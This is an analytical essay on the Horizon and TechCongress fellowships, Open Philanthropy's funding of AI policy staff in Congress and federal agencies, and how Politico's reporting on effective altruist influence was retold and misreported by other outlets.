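TechCongress's one-time AI Safety Fellowship of 2024 is the part of its work closest to Open Philanthropy's interests. TechCongress named no funder in its announcement of the fellowship, and the programme does not appear in the published purpose of any foundation grant in the table.

TechCongress may not have needed a dedicated donor for its AI Safety Fellowship, because it could have paid the fellows from reserves. It had almost $4.5 million in net assets without donor restrictions at the end of 2023. Its *AI Safety Fellowship* page describes plans for "several" fellows, and five fellows at the $190,000 stipend would have cost $950,000 for the year. Whether TechCongress used its reserves is unknown.

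The fellowship was for people with at least seven years of relevant experience or postgraduate study. Fellows were to start in August or September 2024 and help federal agencies carry out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Possible hosts included the Departments of Commerce, State, Energy and Homeland Security. Fellows might test AI models for weaknesses, prepare threat assessments or advise an agency's chief AI officer. TechCongress said the fellowship aimed to address both "present risks and potential harms", so the "safety" in its title did not refer only to long-term AI risk.

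TechCongress later renamed its AI Safety Fellowship, and TechCongress' *AI Security Fellowship* page describes much the same programme. Fellows had to sign a statement that they had no conflict of interest, covering their jobs, board seats, consultancies and sources of financial support, along with the financial interests of partners and dependants. An agency could use this to identify a fellow with shares in an AI company, but not to learn who had funded TechCongress.

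The fellowship was created in 2024 for the executive branch, so Politico's 2023 reporting could not have been about it, even if Open Philanthropy had paid for all of it.

### Contacts between the two programmes

Horizon and TechCongress have a funder in common, the Packard Foundation, which gave Horizon $75,000 in 2024 and has given TechCongress $900,000 in total. The photograph of fellows from both programmes together in January 2026 is evidence that the programmes were in contact, but not that they shared a funder, since people who work on technology policy in Congress have many reasons to attend the same event.

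The programmes also recruit and place fellows separately. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows for 2026, all in congressional offices and committees. Their backgrounds include data science, climate resilience and government modernisation. Horizon's training and placements centre on AI and biotechnology.

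## How the story was used in claims about effective altruist influence

At least five other outlets retold or reused Politico's October story about the Horizon fellows, and none of the five mentioned TechCongress. Their mistakes were mostly about money and motives.

### The first retellings

Fortune's AI newsletter covered the story four days after Politico published it. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Politico came closest to saying this when it quoted critics. Suresh Venkatasubramanian called the network "all kind of hidden", and David Skaggs suspected that Horizon served to mask who was behind the programme. "Covertly" is too strong, because Open Philanthropy advertised the fellowship on its own website.

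Lazzaro also left out Horizon and both organisations' replies. Readers learned that Open Philanthropy paid the fellows but not through which nonprofit, so they could easily have assumed the wrong one. The newsletter then discussed the nearly $69 million that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent on federal lobbying in 2022. Politico had not reported that any of those companies paid for Horizon's fellows.

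*"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), a post on the finance and politics blog Naked Capitalism, did name Horizon, but it described the money that passed through Horizon as "laundered", which suggests a crime that Politico never alleged. The post argued that AI investors had realised that anyone with enough computing power could compete with them, and were spreading fear to get rules that would keep small firms out. Its source for this theory was an unnamed "surveillance state insider". The critics in Politico's story had predicted that licensing would help the leading companies, but Naked Capitalism presented that effect as the purpose of the whole campaign.

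The New American, a right-wing magazine, also turned Deborah Raji's worry that licensing would entrench the largest companies into a claim that Open Philanthropy wanted licensing for that reason. It misreported a $5.2 million grant to the Center for AI Safety as $5.2 billion, which would have been more than a quarter of Dustin Moskovitz's estimated fortune. It also listed OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind as signatories of the extinction letter, although Politico had written that individuals at those companies signed it.

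The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, called Open Philanthropy "left-wing", citing Moskovitz and Tuna's donations to Democrats. Two of the four senators it named as hosting fellows were Republicans. Its article misstated a $50 million investment in Asana as "$50", and a garbled sentence said the fellows came from "a nonprofit it funds through" Horizon, as though there were another organisation between Horizon and the fellows. A reader might have guessed that this was TechCongress, but the article didn't suggest it. The news service also printed Mike Levine's denial that Open Philanthropy had an active role in choosing fellows.

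Effective altruists argued about the October article on the movement's forum. One commenter thought Politico had held criticism of the movement to a lower standard than defences of it. Another objected that the article followed Levine's point about licensing with a rebuttal that contained no argument. But a third found the conflict-of-interest concern reasonable, given the investments, board seat and marriage that connected Open Philanthropy to AI companies.

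The third commenter believed that Open Philanthropy had tried not to use the fellows for its staff's private gain, and guessed, with about 70 percent confidence, that Horizon would not look unusually risky compared with other companies and foundations that court Congress. Politico's December report on the AAAS cohort gives that guess some support, because AI companies were paying for those fellows directly. Another participant told members to stop complaining about journalists and explain their views better to outsiders, because the members' posts on AI risk were full of jargon and assumed that readers already agreed.

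### Politico's late-December article

In a Politico article published on 30 December 2023 and reprinted as *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, Brendan Bordelon made the much broader claim that effective altruists were "dominating" how the White House, Congress and think tanks approached AI. More than half a dozen sceptical researchers told him that a network of staffers in Congress and federal agencies was skewing the debate, and he described that network as "financed by hundreds of millions of EA dollars".

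That figure is far too high for the fellowships. Open Philanthropy's grant for the first cohort and all of Horizon's reported contributions through 2023 total less than $19 million, and part of that paid for fellows at think tanks. The figure makes sense only if it includes grants to research organisations. For example, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy by 2021.

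Several of the critics were anonymous, including the biosecurity researcher who called the movement's arrival "an epic infiltration". They said they withheld their names because they feared losing money from funders linked to effective altruism. That reason is plausible, but their anonymity makes their claims hard to check.

Nancy Connell of Rutgers University said on the record that, during her time at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, her superiors had pressed researchers to present issues as catastrophic to win future Open Philanthropy grants. The centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats "long predated" its first Open Philanthropy grant in 2016. Her account is evidence that a funder can shape a research agenda, but it is not about congressional fellows.

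*DC vs. Silicon Valley* also contains considerable evidence against effective altruist domination. Representative Ted Lieu was noncommittal when an advocate urged him to restrict open-source AI models, and wondered why so few people were lobbying him about bias in facial recognition. Representative Valerie Foushee called existential risks distractions from "the world of science fiction". The economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, said the money for AI policy staff was "overwhelmingly lopsided" in the movement's favour, but he had heard that its members were struggling to get through to policymakers, who found them arrogant and out of touch.

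Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, told Bordelon that working on catastrophic risks did not mean dismissing other research. He pointed out that critics had also called the group's pandemic work speculative before COVID. Samuel Hammond, an economist allied with the movement, said its members sincerely believed what they said about AI, and credited them with being "way ahead of the curve". Their sincerity would count against the charge that they were trying to distract Congress from current harms, but it is little evidence of how much influence they had.

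### The story in 2025 and 2026

Robert Schmad wrote about Horizon again on 6 November 2025, in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. His article relies heavily on the fellowship story and repeats Tim Stretton's complaint about the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress" without mentioning that Stretton made it to Politico two years earlier. Schmad added new material from tax records and Horizon's published profiles of its fellows, and he used export controls on advanced chips, rather than licensing, as his main policy example.

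Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it took no policy positions, that its fellows and donors "span the ideological spectrum", and that host organisations decided what fellows worked on. A source close to Horizon said some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism. Some had published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI and opposing burdensome regulation.

By September 2026, officials in the Trump administration were attacking effective altruism by name. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Beatrice Nolan and Emily Forlini, 2026) quoted a Department of War post that read "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to "strong arm" the military, and Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, called its ideology "dangerous". None of these statements concerns congressional fellows.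 Nolan and Forlini trace the conflict to the movement's presence at AI companies and its association with fears of extinction, which the administration saw as an obstacle to its campaign against AI regulation.

In 2023, Raji and Venkatasubramanian wanted Congress to regulate AI and feared that effective altruists would steer it towards the wrong rules. The Trump administration later feared that effective altruists would get AI regulated at all. Someone who cites the Politico articles to support the administration's view is therefore relying on evidence from people who mostly wanted the opposite policy.

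### How the programme selected fellows

The evidence that Open Philanthropy sought like-minded fellows comes mainly from its own recruitment material. When Open Philanthropy announced the fellowship in 2021, it listed three things it would look for in applicants besides seniority: "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities", aptitude for policy work, and some experience relevant to emerging technology. Longtermism is the view that people today should give great weight to how their actions affect the distant future.

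In August 2021, during an Open Philanthropy question session on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone asked how the programme's goals differed from those of TechCongress and AAAS. The reply was that participants would have a very similar experience, but that the organisers were "particularly excited" to support people who shared their focus on the long-term implications of a few technologies. The respondent plainly regarded TechCongress as a separate programme with different selection criteria.

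The answer came from the Technology Policy Fellowship account, which belonged to the team helping Open Philanthropy run the programme. Luke Muehlhauser, the responsible officer at Open Philanthropy, was answering questions about its vision. The fellowship account also published the application prompts, including one about how applicants' interests and plans aligned with Open Philanthropy's goals.

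A document Politico found, last updated a year later in August 2022, used softer language. It said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. By October 2023, Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer included this language. Spokespeople for both organisations told Politico that neither screened applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk.

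Those denials are only partly consistent with the earlier documents. A person can be interested in AI's long-term effects without expecting a catastrophe, and Horizon may well have dropped the old criterion when it took over. Levine's narrower statement, that Open Philanthropy had no active role in screening, could be true if the consultants made the decisions. But in 2021 the consultants were recruiting for a programme that openly wanted people aligned with Open Philanthropy's priorities. The programme therefore had a preference about what applicants considered important, even if nobody asked them how likely they thought extinction was.

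The 2021 preference doesn't show what later fellows believed. The critical essays the Washington Examiner mentioned are evidence of some disagreement among them, but they are too few to show how common it was.

### How fellows reached their offices

Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* gives rules for the 2022 application round that are consistent with Remco Zwetsloot's statement that Horizon did not direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Finalists drew up their own shortlists and had to find their own host, while staff coached them for interviews and introduced them to hiring managers. Congressional finalists who did not find an office within three weeks had to leave the programme. All fifteen finalists in the previous round had found a host.

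This process could still put many fellows in the offices that mattered most to AI policy without Open Philanthropy assigning them there. People trained in AI would naturally approach senators who were writing AI bills, and those senators needed them most. Open Philanthropy did keep some control over how long fellows stayed, because an extension required its agreement as well as the fellow's and the host's.

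The Washington Examiner reported in November 2025 that Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The split makes it hard to describe the programme as a Democratic operation, despite Moskovitz and Tuna's political donations. It is weaker evidence that the programme was not trying to influence AI policy, since anyone who wanted to change the law would want allies in both parties.

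Open Philanthropy wrote in 2021 that an unnamed "institutional partner" would help train its congressional fellows, and that this partner had found placements for all of the "dozens" of people it had trained. The partner could have been TechCongress, because AAAS had trained far more than dozens of fellows by then. But this is only a guess, since the same web page lists TechCongress as a comparable programme without identifying it as the partner.

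Open Philanthropy also wrote that it would pay some fellows directly and others through a think tank or "partner organization". If TechCongress was the partner, the two programmes may have worked together more closely in 2022 than the grant records suggest. That would not mean Open Philanthropy was funding TechCongress's own fellows, and Politico reported nothing about the arrangement.

### What fellows did in their offices

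Politico wrote that Horizon fellows "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills", but its evidence was weak. The Open Philanthropy web page described what congressional fellows would generally do, and the photographs from the Senate forum showed only that two fellows had attended.

The statements that host offices gave for *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* were more specific, though not by much:

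| Host office | What it told Politico about its fellow |
|---|---|
| Senator Heinrich | Always worked under senior aides and legislative staff; the senator decided policy |
| Senator Young | Had "limited involvement in AI policymaking" and concentrated on his work for a biotechnology commission |
| House Science Committee | Worked under policy staff on the committee's AI priorities, including innovation and competitiveness |
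| Senate Commerce Committee | Worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, which includes some AI research provisions |
| Senator Blumenthal | Would not say whether the fellow was working on AI licensing |
| Senator Rounds | Did not respond |

The offices had a reason to play down the fellows' importance, and even a supervised junior adviser can shape a bill by choosing which options a senator sees. But the Young and Commerce statements are still useful because they describe work not closely related to the argument over AI licensing.

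Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy about similarly varied work by fellows outside Congress, including work on auditing AI tools for equity, technology infrastructure in Africa, and Russian biotechnology. Another fellow had helped run the Department of Health and Human Services' programme of free COVID tests and masks. Zwetsloot chose these examples himself, so they may not be typical, but auditing AI for equity is the kind of present-day issue that critics feared the fellows would crowd out.

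Two of Horizon's profiles, which Schmad found for the Washington Examiner, describe work closer to effective altruists' policy goals. One describes a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee "supporting export controls". The other describes a fellow at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers those controls, who researched whether they could reduce combined AI and biological risks. Both fellows were offered government jobs afterwards.

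Jobs like these were part of the original plan. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2021 that much of the programme's value would come from moving fellows into careers that included time in government. Horizon's community had grown to more than 100 fellows and alumni by July 2026, according to Binghamton University. If the fellowship has changed policy, it may have done so slowly through the people who stayed, which would be much harder to trace than the drafting of one bill.

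### The licensing plan and the GAIN AI Act

Senator Blumenthal's licensing plan with Senator Josh Hawley is the 2023 case that most suggests influence, because Blumenthal's Horizon fellow had come from OpenAI, whose chief executive wanted licensing. Blumenthal's spokesperson told Politico that the senator made "his own, independent decisions" and put consumers ahead of industry.

Blumenthal could have gotten the idea from several other people. Sam Altman and RAND's Jeff Alstott had promoted it on Capitol Hill, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, whose research Open Philanthropy had funded, also advocated it. Politico cited no draft, email or witness tying the fellow to the plan's text. The fellow may have helped write the plan, but the published evidence shows only that someone with relevant experience worked in the same office.

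The 2025 case is the GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced that August to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. By November senators had added it to their version of the annual defence bill. Many effective altruists support limits on chip exports to China, and Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

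Schmad reported that the fellow worked in Banks's office earlier, when his staff and Senator Elizabeth Warren's were drafting letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. He did not establish that the fellow worked on the letters or was still there when Banks's staff wrote the bill. Banks also had little need of a fellow to interest him in export controls, which national security hawks favour for their own reasons. Stretton's old remark about the AI industry doesn't fit this example well, because the letters criticised one of the industry's largest companies.

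The evidence of influence is stronger for RAND, which Open Philanthropy also funded. In October 2023, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, said at an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action expected the following week, according to the Washington Examiner. Matheny may have overstated RAND's importance, but he was a participant describing a specific contribution. Neither Politico nor the Examiner found a comparable statement about a Horizon fellow and either bill.
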